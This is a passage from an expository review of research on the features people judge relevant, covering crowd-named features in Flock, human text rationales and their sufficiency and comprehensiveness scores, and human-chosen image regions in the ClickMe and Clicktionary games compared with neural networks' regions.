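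The final model, with all 57 questions, had an R² of about 0.9. This means almost nothing, because a regression on 57 columns of random numbers for 64 people would be expected to reach 57/63, also about 0.9. Bongard and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have fitted coincidences, because they had no separate users to test it on. The single questions are better evidence, at least near the top of the list, though an R² of 0.17 from 12 answers could easily be luck.

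### Comparing two examples

Cheng and Bernstein (2015) tested people's features more carefully in *Flock*, a system that pays online workers to name features and then trains a model on those features. When they asked workers directly what makes a joke popular, they got answers like "it makes me laugh". So Flock shows each worker two unlabeled examples, one from each class. The worker guesses which is which, then writes down how to tell them apart.

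Three workers for each of a hundred such pairs give about 300 reasons. Software groups similar reasons, and other workers turn each group into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person in a video keeps shifting their eyes. More workers answer the question for every example, and a learning algorithm sets the weight of each answer.

Cheng and Bernstein borrowed the idea of pairs from research on analogy, which found that people notice surface details when they look at one example and deeper structure when they compare two. Pairs should also help for the simpler reason that workers can ignore anything the two examples share, since it doesn't help tell them apart. Someone telling one warbler from another, for example, can't rely on shape and must look for a difference in colour or markings. The people who ticked attributes of birds had no second bird to compare.

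Hiding the answer also seems to help. In early versions, workers knew which example was which and only had to give a reason. Cheng and Bernstein found that workers thought harder about the differences when they had to guess. This may be because people can easily justify an answer they already know, but need some basis for a guess.

A single pair can also mislead, because two paintings differ in many ways unrelated to who painted them. Flock relies on many pairs and on the algorithm to filter out these differences. The features' average correlation with the right answer was only 0.15.

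Cheng and Bernstein tried the system on six tasks, each with equal numbers of examples from two classes. For each task, they picked ten of the workers' features at random, trained a model on them, and compared it with workers who simply guessed the answer.

| Task | Workers' direct guesses | Model with workers' features | Model with automatic features | Model with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley | 64% | 74% | 69% | 77% |
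| Honest or fake hotel review | 65% | 72% | 87% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 78% | 72% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 63% | 56% | 65% |
| Answer that the asker chose as best | 60% | 65% | 57% | 71% |
| Truth or lie on video | 53% | 61% | – | – |

Predictions based on the workers' features were more accurate than the workers' own guesses in five of the six tasks. Some of the features were ones a specialist might choose. For example, workers noticed that flowers, especially lilies, suggest a painting is by Monet. For detecting fake reviews, though, automatic counts of words and word pairs worked far better than the features the workers named.

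Two of the tasks allow a rough comparison with expert choices. For Wikipedia articles and best answers, Cheng and Bernstein also programmed nine features like those that earlier research had found most predictive. These reached 77% and 62%, compared with 78% and 65% for the workers' features. With only 400 and 200 examples, the differences could be chance, but the workers' features did at least about as well. The workers had an advantage because people assigned the values of their features, and a program can count an article's headings more easily than it can decide whether the introduction is strong.

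The workers were much worse at saying which features mattered most. For each task, ten of them ranked the ten features by importance, and Cheng and Bernstein compared the rankings with each feature's actual correlation with the answer. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The values ran from −0.18 to 0.16. Ten features form 45 pairs, so even the highest value means the workers ordered about 26 pairs correctly and 19 incorrectly. Repetition was the best clue to whether a joke was popular, but the workers ranked it last on average. The number of workers who had suggested a feature was also an unreliable guide to its importance, with values between −0.24 and 0.56.

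This may explain why people's knowledge helped in Flock but not in the family study. Cheng and Bernstein needed workers only to name features that the model didn't have, and an algorithm then weighted them. Filippova and colleagues already had the variables and asked people how important each one was, a task at which Flock's workers did little better than chance. But those workers were laypeople, and experts might rank features better.

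## Words people highlight as reasons for a text's label

Flock's workers had to guess the answer before they gave a reason, whereas people who highlight words in a text usually have its label already. Researchers call the highlighted words a rationale, and they often score an explanation of a text model by how much it overlaps with a human rationale. This makes sense only if the model relies on the same words.

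### Instructions for highlighting

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets with human rationales, on tasks ranging from film reviews to reports of clinical trials. It distinguishes rationales that contain enough evidence for the label from ones that contain all of it. The difference is large for long texts. The film reviews' original annotators didn't have to find all the evidence, and they highlighted 7% to 9% of the text. Annotators hired for *ERASER* to mark all the evidence highlighted 19%. For the clinical trials, the share rose from about 1.3% to 4.5% when medical professionals marked all the evidence. An unmarked word in the original data may therefore be irrelevant, or it may be good evidence that the annotator didn't need.

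Some highlighting instructions depend on the label. In the e-SNLI dataset, people compare two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If it follows, they must highlight at least one word in the first sentence. If it contradicts the first, they must highlight a word in each. If it does neither, they may highlight words only in the second.

Annotators also differ in whether they know the correct label before they start highlighting. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, used two sets of highlights for sentences from film reviews. For one set, annotators first labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral, and Brandl and Eberle kept only the highlights from those who chose the correct label. For the other, annotators knew the correct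 label from the start. Neither set includes the words that led people to a wrong label, although those words might also mislead a model.

Even people who agree on a label may highlight different words. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement between 0.62 and 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Some of these figures compare each annotator with a majority that includes their own vote, which makes agreement look higher. For climate claims paired with Wikipedia passages, Brandl and Eberle's three annotators reached only 0.36. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 0.49, on a similar scale, for highlights in English posts that three people had each checked for hate speech. Those people agreed less about the labels (0.42).

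### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two scores measure how much a model depends on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is high if the model remains about as confident when it sees only those words. Comprehensiveness is high if it becomes much less confident when they are missing. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define them as

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlighted words))

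comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(remaining words))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted from the full text. That label may be wrong, so both scores concern the model's output rather than the correct label.

Suppose a model's confidence in a label varies as follows:

| Input | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 |
| Highlighted words only | 0.60 |
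| Remaining words only | 0.55 |
| Empty input | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.70, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The highlights seem fairly sufficient but not very comprehensive.

The empty input changes that impression. With no words at all, the model is still 50% confident, so highlighting nothing would give a sufficiency of 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60. The most that any deletion could be expected to cost is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, which Carton and colleagues call the null difference. They use it to put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

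normalised sufficiency = (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25

normalised comprehensiveness = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875

The full text raises the model's confidence by 0.40 over an empty input. The highlighted words alone raise it by 0.10, a quarter of that gain. The other words alone raise it by only 0.05, so removing the highlighted words loses seven eighths of the gain. The remaining 0.25 appears only when the model sees both parts, much as the number of legs and wings mattered only together in the spider example.

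DeYoung and colleagues instead define sufficiency as the loss of confidence, so a lower score is better. The same highlights would score 0.30 under their definition.

### How human highlights scored

Carton and colleagues computed these scores for human rationales in six datasets, which differ in task and in how the highlights came about.

| Dataset | What the label says | How the highlights came about | Share of text |
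|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Whether a comment contains a personal attack | People marked every attack | 19% |
| SST | Whether a snippet of a film review is positive | A program derived them from people's ratings of phrases | 35% |
| Movie | Whether a whole film review is positive | People marked some of the evidence | 11% |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer about a passage is true | The two to four sentences needed for the answer | 23% |
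| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | One continuous extract, plus the claim | 24% |
| E-SNLI | How two sentences are related | People marked all relevant words | 25% |

In SST, people only rated the sentiment of phrases. A program then picked the reasons, choosing phrases whose sentiment was stronger than that of any of their parts. It can also be unclear whether a dataset's highlights are meant to cover all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues list FEVER among the datasets whose highlights more or less do, but Carton and colleagues do not list it there.

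They tested four types of model: logistic regression, random forests, LSTMs and RoBERTa. An LSTM is a neural network that processes words in order. RoBERTa is a larger network, already trained on a lot of other text. It was a standard choice in 2020 and the most accurate of the four.

Human rationales did not reliably score well. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. Their comprehensiveness was 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the two simpler models.

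The pattern doesn't show that the simpler models reasoned more like people. Differences in confidence could explain part of it, because Carton and colleagues compared the four types of model using scores before normalisation. If a weak model is 55% confident with the full text and 50% confident with none, even an empty highlight has a sufficiency of 0.95, and comprehensiveness can hardly exceed 0.05. RoBERTa may also need more context. In logistic regression, a word has the same weight wherever it occurs, whereas its representation in RoBERTa depends on the surrounding words, and deleting those can leave an ungrammatical fragment unlike anything in RoBERTa's training data.

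RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores kept fluctuating in later passes. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore depend on when their training stopped.

### Why a reasonable highlight can score badly

People sometimes leave out context that the model needs. In an example from FEVER, the claim is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. One sentence of the text introduces *No Way Out* as an album by Puff Daddy, and the next gives the release date but calls the album only "it". The human highlight omits the album's title. A person who has read the earlier sentence knows what "it" means, but the highlighted words given to the model don't identify the album. The highlight's sufficiency was 0.005.

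In other cases, people leave out evidence because they have already found enough. One comment in WikiAttack contains two personal attacks, and the annotator marked only one. The marked attack alone was enough for the model, so sufficiency was 1.0, but the unmarked attack was also enough, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. The unmarked attack is redundant, like crown colour in the eight-bird example. A person who omits it has explained the label adequately, even if they haven't followed the instruction to mark every attack.

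The model or the score can also be at fault. In one E-SNLI example, one sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch and the other that he is "laying" down on it. Those two words are a good reason to label the sentences contradictory. The model needed them to make its prediction (comprehensiveness was 0.999) but couldn't make it from them alone (sufficiency was 0.002). Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned the rule that a person would expect.

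Their last example is a friendly comment from WikiAttack. The annotator correctly highlighted nothing, because the comment contained no attack. The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty input, so the empty highlight had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Normalisation corrects for this. Across the dataset, highlights for comments without attacks were barely more informative to the model than an empty input.

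Low sufficiency can also be a good sign, because good evidence should make a model less confident in its first answer if that answer was wrong. This may be why RoBERTa was right more often on MultiRC when it saw only the highlighted sentences, although their sufficiency was just 0.85. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell.

Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on highlighted words alone, so that fragments would be familiar to it. Its accuracy on highlighted text improved on four of the six datasets, most clearly on E-SNLI. But the highlights in E-SNLI can reveal the answer. When the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, people were allowed to mark words only in the second sentence. They marked 16% of the text in these pairs, and nearly 40% when the second sentence followed from the first. A model trained on highlights could learn to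 recognise the first kind of pair from how few words remain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the annotation rules rather than the meaning of the words.

To test whether highlighted words were redundant or depended on each other, Carton and colleagues randomly moved more and more of them from the highlight back to the rest of the text. If the words are redundant, those still highlighted are enough to predict the label, so sufficiency falls slowly. But the model can soon predict the label from the rest of the text too, so comprehensiveness falls quickly. If the words depend on each other, sufficiency falls quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. Highlights were mostly redundant in the three datasets of single texts (WikiAttack, SST and Movie). In E-SNLI and MultiRC, where the model has to relate two pieces of text, the highlighted words depended more on each other.

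### Do sufficient highlights make better training data?

If people mark the right evidence, directing a model's attention to it during training might make the model more accurate. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficiency predicts when this will work. They used six datasets, including SST, e-SNLI and one about hate speech, and divided some to make 14 tasks. Their four models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) were small by current standards, with 110 to 160 million parameters.

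Attention weights in a network such as BERT determine how much each word contributes to the network's representation of the others. Kamp and colleagues added a penalty during training when these weights differed from the human highlights. This improved the average result on 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT and GPT-Neo, 7 for Pythia and 8 for ModernBERT. The clearest gain was in recognising arguments, where BERT's score rose by 14% on topics that were not in its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The highlights may have helped it learn what an argument looks like instead of memorising each topic's vocabulary.

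Sufficiency did not predict these gains well. Kamp and colleagues measure it as DeYoung and colleagues do, by how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the highlighted words. They rename it "contextual impact" because it also depends on the words that people didn't highlight. In one film review, the model was more confident that the text was positive when it saw only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the whole sentence, because the other words pushed the prediction away from positive.

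The researchers expected models to do better on texts with low contextual impact, where the highlights were enough. Instead, models generally predicted better on the 10% of texts with the highest impact than on the 10% with the lowest. Part of this result follows from how the score is calculated. If p is the probability of the correct label, as in their film example, an impact of 0.6 is possible only if the full text gives that label a probability of at least 0.6, so the prediction must be right. An impact of −0.6 is possible only if the full text gives it at most 0.4, so the prediction must be wrong when there are two labels. The reversal therefore shows that the score mixes the strength of the highlighted words with the success of the original prediction, not that good highlights are harmful.

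For the hate-speech data, Kamp and colleagues compared the words highlighted by at least one annotator with the words highlighted by all of them. The first set was more sufficient for all four models and mostly better for training. Words that only one annotator considered relevant evidently carried information for the models.

But the words a model attends to can change without affecting its accuracy. Muscato and colleagues trained a Portuguese version of BERT to detect offensive comments about Brazilian politicians, directing its attention either to words that experts had highlighted or to random words. Accuracy was 90.4% in both cases, with one training run each. The experts' highlights made the attention weights more convincing, with a score of 0.72 for overlap with human rationales, compared with 0.37 for random words. They also made the weights more faithful, since removing the words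 the model attended to reduced its confidence by 0.45, compared with 0.27 for random words.

### Highlights and language models' own reasons

Large language models can highlight words themselves. Brandl and Eberle asked four fairly small ones (versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral) to label a text and then, if the label was right, to name the words that supported it. The researchers compared these words with people's highlights on three tasks: judging sentiment in film reviews, finding signs of forced labour in news articles, and checking climate claims.

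Agreement depended heavily on the task. For English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48. It was higher for overtime and violence, where articles contain obvious keywords such as "hours", than for abuse of vulnerability. For climate claims, it was 0.12 to 0.24, but people agreed with each other at only 0.36 on that task, so a low score there can't show that a model reasons unlike people.

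Brandl and Eberle also masked words and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Masking the words that the models named had at least as much effect as masking the ones people had highlighted. Both had more effect than masking words chosen by two feature attribution methods, which calculate importance from the network's internal workings. But the comparison was uneven, because Brandl and Eberle sorted the human and model highlights by testing which words caused the biggest drop, while the attribution methods' words were ordered by those methods' own rankings. Masking the models' chosen words in random order had a smaller effect.

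The attribution methods often gave the highest scores to formatting, such as the start-of-text marker. The network needs that marker for its internal processing, but no annotator would highlight it as a sign of forced labour. People's most influential highlights included descriptions of experiences, such as "One year I was pregnant", while the models' included organisations, places and figures. Brandl and Eberle found this contrast in an exploratory analysis assisted by another language model. When they checked it with simple word statistics, people's and models' highlights differed only modestly.

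### Predictive words that puzzle readers

Some words predict a label well although few people would highlight them. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, found many such words in Amazon reviews. For each of five product categories, they trained a logistic regression on 200,000 reviews. The word "problems" predicted a positive review, and for car products "fit" predicted a negative one.

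Readers find this puzzling because they judge the word by its meaning, while the model has learned when customers use it. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". Customers expect a car part to fit, so they tend to mention it only when it doesn't. The same word can also be positive for one kind of product and negative for another. "Minutes" was positive for car products, because reviews describe installing them in five minutes, and negative for pet products, because reviews describe them breaking within minutes.

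Qu and colleagues tested whether further explanation helps. Each of 300 people saw four puzzling words, decided whether each word suggested a positive or negative review, and listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. They also said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. The right answer was always yes, because removing any of the words made the classifier significantly worse.

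Without help, people chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Only 25% of their answers both had the right sentiment and accepted the word as strong evidence. The test included words with no clear sentiment as well as words like "problems", whose meaning suggests the wrong sentiment. If all the words had been like "problems", people should have done worse than guessing.

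Other groups saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, a sample of those reviews, or common phrases from them. Two groups saw the chart with either the reviews or the phrases. The table shows which groups did significantly better than people without help.

| Explanation | Chose the right sentiment | Also accepted the word as evidence | Listed valid situations |
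|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chart and reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chart and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chart reveals the sentiment, so people who saw it answered correctly. But they couldn't explain the answer any better, and they didn't find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Both combinations improved those ratings, though not people's confidence in their answers. Phrases with the chart worked best, probably because the chart shows the word's sentiment and the phrases show the reason for it. Some people worked out reasons that no phrase could supply, including one who wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works".

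These explanations describe the reviews, not how the classifier works. The classifier had a weight for each single word and could not tell whether "no" came directly before "problems". It also ignored very common words, probably including "no". The phrase "no problems" is a good reason to call a review positive, but the classifier never used it. It would count "problems" in favour of a positive label even in a complaint about "problems with" a product. Readers who see the highlighted phrases may therefore trust the classifier more because they believe it handles negation. An interface that showed only words people endorse would avoid this confusion by leaving out "problems", but it would also hide the classifier's mistake.

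Developers could at least use a language model to find words that seem positive but have a negative weight before readers notice them. Those words may need further explanation. Qu and colleagues asked a language model how positive 600 words seemed, and its answers correlated at 0.91 with people's judgments.

Nearby phrases can't explain every puzzling word. In reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" is a sign that the review is fake. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, gave language models 30 words that reliably separated real reviews from fake ones and asked what patterns might explain them. The models generated the hypothesis that fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names, while genuine ones describe specific features of the room.

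A plausible pattern may be false, so Qu and colleagues tested whether the patterns helped four language models classify the Chicago reviews. All four became more accurate, but only by about two to five percentage points. The models received all the patterns at once, so the test can't confirm the explanation of "Chicago" in particular. Their best F1 score, which combines how many of the fakes a model finds with how often it is right when it labels a review fake, was 0.66, compared with 0.88 for a logistic regression on single words. Either the patterns miss much of the information in the words, or the language models applied them badly.

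However, a classifier trained on the Chicago reviews classified reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles better when it used the patterns than when it used single words. Someone writing a fake review of a Houston hotel has little reason to mention Chicago, but may well repeat "Houston".

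## Image regions people reveal so that a partner can recognise an object

Players who reveal parts of an image to a partner can tell how well they are doing by whether the partner recognises the object. The people who ticked attributes of birds or highlighted words had no partner to give them this feedback.

### One player reveals, the other names

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) describes Clicktionary, an online game for two people. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph. The other, the student, starts with a blank screen and has to type what the photograph shows, such as "dog". As the teacher moves the mouse over the photograph, small squares of it, called "bubbles", appear on the student's screen. Each covers about 0.4% of the photograph. The players swap roles after every round.

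A pair's score was the number of bubbles the teacher placed before the student gave the right answer, so lower was better. Skipping an image added 100 bubbles to the score, and players could see how they compared with the ten best teams. This scoring penalised redundancy, because revealing a dog's second eye added as much to the score as revealing the first. The bird questionnaire had no such penalty for an extra tick.

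After the teacher clicked, bubbles kept appearing under the cursor until the student answered, and each had to be close to the one before. These rules prevented teachers from scattering bubbles across the picture or drawing a shape with them for the student to guess. But a teacher who moved from one useful part to another also revealed whatever lay between them.

The teacher doesn't have to name any of these parts, so someone who has never heard the word "nape" can still uncover one. The student needs to know only the everyday name of the object. Unfamiliar terms therefore can't affect which regions people choose, though they may have put people off some of the bird attributes.

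Linsley and colleagues ran three experiments, with 46, 14 and 12 players. The first two used 100 photographs each and the third used 80. All three also included the same ten extra images. The researchers averaged the bubbles from all the pairs to make an "importance map" of each image. On a picture of glasses, for example, the frame mattered more than the lenses.

The researchers measured agreement by splitting the players into random halves and comparing how each half's average map ranked the pixels. The correlations were 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85. Two individual players would agree less, because averaging smooths out personal differences. The maps of the ten shared images correlated at 0.55 between the first two experiments.

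In the third experiment, people's maps correlated at only 0.14 with maps of where other people's attention went when they viewed the same images without a task, so people were not simply uncovering whatever stood out.

The maps also had little in common with the regions used by VGG16, a popular image-recognition network at the time. A method that traces the network's output back through its layers to the pixels gave a correlation of 0.33, while one that measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel gave 0.03. Both methods describe the same network, so a low correlation may partly reflect the method.

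*GLIMPSE* (2025) gives a more striking example from models that answer questions about images. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of −0.20 between the regions one such model relied on and the regions people attended to. A new method gave +0.25, but the method may not explain the whole difference, because the second test used another model and perhaps other images. Some disagreement remained. When asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, people focused on the player, while the model relied on the clay surface and the lines, which seem more useful for answering.

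### A neural network as the partner

Clicktionary had to match players in pairs, which limited it to a few hundred images. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning What and Where to Attend*, therefore replaced the student with a neural network. In the new game, ClickMe, the player saw a photograph with its category written above it and painted over the most informative parts. The network classified the image from those parts, slightly enlarged. A round ended when the correct category was among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Players earned points for the time left, and the top scorers in regular contests won gift cards.

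Between February and September 2017, 1,235 people produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images from ImageNet. In pictures of animals they nearly always chose parts of the face, even for snakes. For vehicles they favoured parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits. Maps of the same image by two randomly chosen players had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different images. Maps of different images probably correlate because people tend to click near the centre of any picture.

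The network succeeded in about half of the rounds. Five random guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would include the right one 0.5% of the time, so the regions people chose gave this network a lot of information.

Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players learned to choose regions that suited the network instead of ones they would find useful themselves. The 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.6% of rounds in both the first and the second half of their games. On the ten images that both games included, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps correlated at 0.59, about as well as the maps from two Clicktionary experiments correlated with each other.

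Players earned points for helping a network recognise objects, but they did not improve with practice. The feedback may have been too limited to learn from. Players knew only whether and when the network succeeded, not which part of the image had helped, and the average player saw 380 images from 1,000 categories.

### Recognising an animal from 6% of the pixels

Linsley and colleagues then tested whether the chosen regions helped people who hadn't played. They briefly showed 120 people photographs, half of them of animals. Each person had 550 milliseconds to see the image and press a key for "animal" or "not an animal". Noise covered most of the image and left only a certain amount of its most important area visible. The researchers used the ClickMe maps to decide what was important for half of the participants, and a map of what had caught people's attention when they looked at the image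 freely for the other half.

With the ClickMe maps, people reached their best accuracy once 40% of the important area was visible, which was only 6% of the pixels. With the attention maps, they reached it only when they saw the whole photograph.

A small, well-chosen region therefore supplied nearly all the information people could use at that speed. This is direct evidence that people can choose features that inform others. However, a face that shows something is an animal may not show which species it is. The study also compared the chosen regions with regions that attract attention, not with the best possible ones, so people may have missed more informative regions.

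It is less clear how much of this success is due to having a partner and a reward, because none of these experiments had people choose regions of the same images both with and without a partner. The best available evidence comes from differences between Clicktionary pairs. The pairs who needed fewer bubbles agreed more with one another (0.94 compared with 0.89 for the less efficient pairs in the first experiment, and 0.92 compared with 0.84 in the second), and their choices were concentrated in smaller areas. So the choices that worked best tended to be alike, although some pairs may have scored well because the student was good at guessing. Replacing the human student with a network seems to have changed people's choices little. Perhaps it was enough for players to believe that their partner needed the information and that speed mattered.

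### People's regions compared with 84 networks

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, later used the ClickMe maps to compare people with 84 image models. For each model, they measured how sensitive its answer was to each pixel and correlated the result with the human map. They expressed this correlation as a percentage of the agreement between two groups of people, which was 0.66.

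DenseNet121 matched people best, scoring 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match worsened as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. As a check, Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps into a single map, brightest near the middle, and used it for every image. Only half of the networks matched people better than this fixed map.

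Even when the match is poor, the regions people chose may be useful to a network, because they may carry the same information as the regions it relies on. In a second experiment that tested this more directly, Fel and colleagues gradually revealed the areas that Clicktionary players had considered important, and both people and networks classified the image as showing an animal or not. Each score was relative to that person's or network's best performance. One modern network, a vision transformer (ViT), needed more of the important area than people did to approach its best performance.

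People's choices were therefore less useful to this network than to other people. The noise around the revealed area could partly explain the gap, because networks usually learn from intact photographs. But anyone who used the same regions to explain the network's predictions would assume that the network could use them as a person does.

### Training networks towards the maps

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to rely more on the regions that people chose. Their method, the "neural harmonizer", adds a penalty to the usual measure of error:

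total loss = classification loss + λ × difference between the two maps

λ sets how much the difference between the person's map and the network's matters. Fel and colleagues compare the maps at several levels of detail and count only areas more important than average. ImageNet images without a human map contribute only the classification loss.

This raised the ViT's match with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and also improved its accuracy by 4%. When the researchers revealed the images gradually, the retrained ViT used the visible areas much more like people did, although they hadn't trained it for that test. Three other networks also matched people better after training, though one became only slightly more accurate.

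Linsley and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2018, using a network with a built-in attention mechanism. On a set of about 330,000 training images, adding the ClickMe maps cut the network's error rate from 53.9% to 49.3%. When the researchers replaced each map with a plain rectangle around the same area, the error rose to 58.1%. The detail of people's choices therefore mattered, unlike in the Portuguese text model, where random words gave the same accuracy as experts' highlights. The benefit was smaller on the full ImageNet training set, where only 16% of images had maps and the error fell from 27.3% to 26.2%.

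Newer research still finds that the most accurate networks use different regions from people. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the network that best matched the ClickMe maps had been trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it. It accounted for about half of the variation in the maps. More accurate networks matched people less, as they began to use background textures, overall image statistics and even labels or watermarks in the photographs. Such clues can be informative about the correct category. If most photographs of one kind of fish came from the same website, the site's watermark would help identify the fish, but only in photographs from that site.

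These comparisons cover networks that classify images, so the trend may not hold for the large models that now answer questions about pictures. The match also depends on the goal of training, not only on accuracy. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the network's design and training data the same and varied only this goal, from just predicting labels to just learning which images were likely to occur. On ClickMe and five other comparisons with people, networks trained on a mixture of the two goals matched people most closely.

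### Finding what a model's feature responds to

In ClickMe, people chose regions and a network had to use them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reversed the roles and asked people to work out what a network's features respond to. They studied six vision transformers, two that had learned from labelled images and four foundation models, which are trained on large general image collections for use in many tasks.

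A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Colin and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, which represents the network's activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 559 images, they tested the three features that contributed most to each model's prediction.

Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and an artificial image made to activate it as much as possible. They then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. Other participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people.

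The score for a click depends on p, the share of pixels where the feature is less active than at the clicked point. Here m is the same share for a point of average activity:

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a point of average activity scores 0.5, or 50 on the percentage scale used for the results, and a perfect click scores 100. Colin and colleagues call 50 the level of chance. By this formula, though, random clicks would average 75 − 50m, where m is the share of pixels below average, so they would average 50 only if m were 0.5. For a feature concentrated in a small area, m might be 0.8 and random clicks would average 35. The scoring therefore doesn't give concentrated features a higher baseline.

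The table combines these results with accuracy figures from a shorter paper, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | Learned from | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 | 78.9% |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 | 78.2% |
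| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 | 78.2% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 | 83.9% |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 | 80.0% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 | 84.0% |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, which is the same size. In the clicking task, the difference from the smaller ViT-S was tiny for CLIP and DINOv3. The test may also have favoured the models that learned from labels, because it used ImageNet photographs and features that mattered for ImageNet's categories.

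People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating these features and agreed least about what they were. As with the graphs of data over time, how well people felt they understood was a poor indicator of how well they did.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and the click score (−0.48), but with only six models, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. People did better with models whose features were active in small, confined areas (0.91). They also did better with models that grouped objects into broad categories as people do (0.84), though this correlation was smaller and not significant in a second dataset.

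A closer match between a model's regions and the regions people attend to made little apparent difference (0.14). Colin and colleagues point out that a model can use the same part of an image as a person and still respond to something there that the person can't make sense of. A heat map over a dog's face shows the reader where to look, but not whether the model responded to the eyes, the fur or the lighting.

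Training on human judgments can make features easier to interpret, but in one case the model became less accurate. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, compared DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on people's judgments of which images look alike. With fine-tuning, the click score rose from 71.2 to 86.8, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. The fine-tuned model's features covered smaller areas and depended less on the surrounding scene, which the researchers say may explain the drop in accuracy.

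## Effects of showing people the features they find relevant

People can find a feature easy to interpret without using the model any better. Explanations usually accompany a decision, such as whether to accept a diagnosis or an estimated price. An explanation that names only features people consider relevant may help them decide, or they may just like it more.

The main risk is over-reliance, where people follow a model's prediction even when it is wrong. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that written explanations increase over-reliance because people tend to believe plausible explanations without checking them closely. Explanations that use familiar, relevant features could be especially plausible.

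### Greying out words that readers find irrelevant

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with film reviews. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative, with help from a BERT-based model. The researchers trained the model on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right 85.2% of the time.

The ordinary explanation highlighted the ten words that contributed most to the prediction, in blue for positive and red for negative. LIME, a feature attribution method, estimated these contributions by approximating the full model with a simple linear one around a single review. The explanation often highlighted words like "this" and "movie", which don't indicate the reviewer's opinion.

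Lai and colleagues asked people which words they considered relevant in ten reviews. They picked reviews whose important words also appeared in many others. One group wrote down the words they would use to judge each review. Another group said whether each word the model had highlighted should count.

This gave about 100 judgments per person, enough to train a second, very small model that predicted which words in new reviews the person would find relevant. The model represented each word as 100 numbers that reflect how people use it, so it could generalise from "excellent" to "superb". Its examples of irrelevant words were random words the person hadn't selected. Words people had explicitly rejected were less reliable examples, because people tended to reject a negative word in a positive review even when it clearly expressed an opinion.

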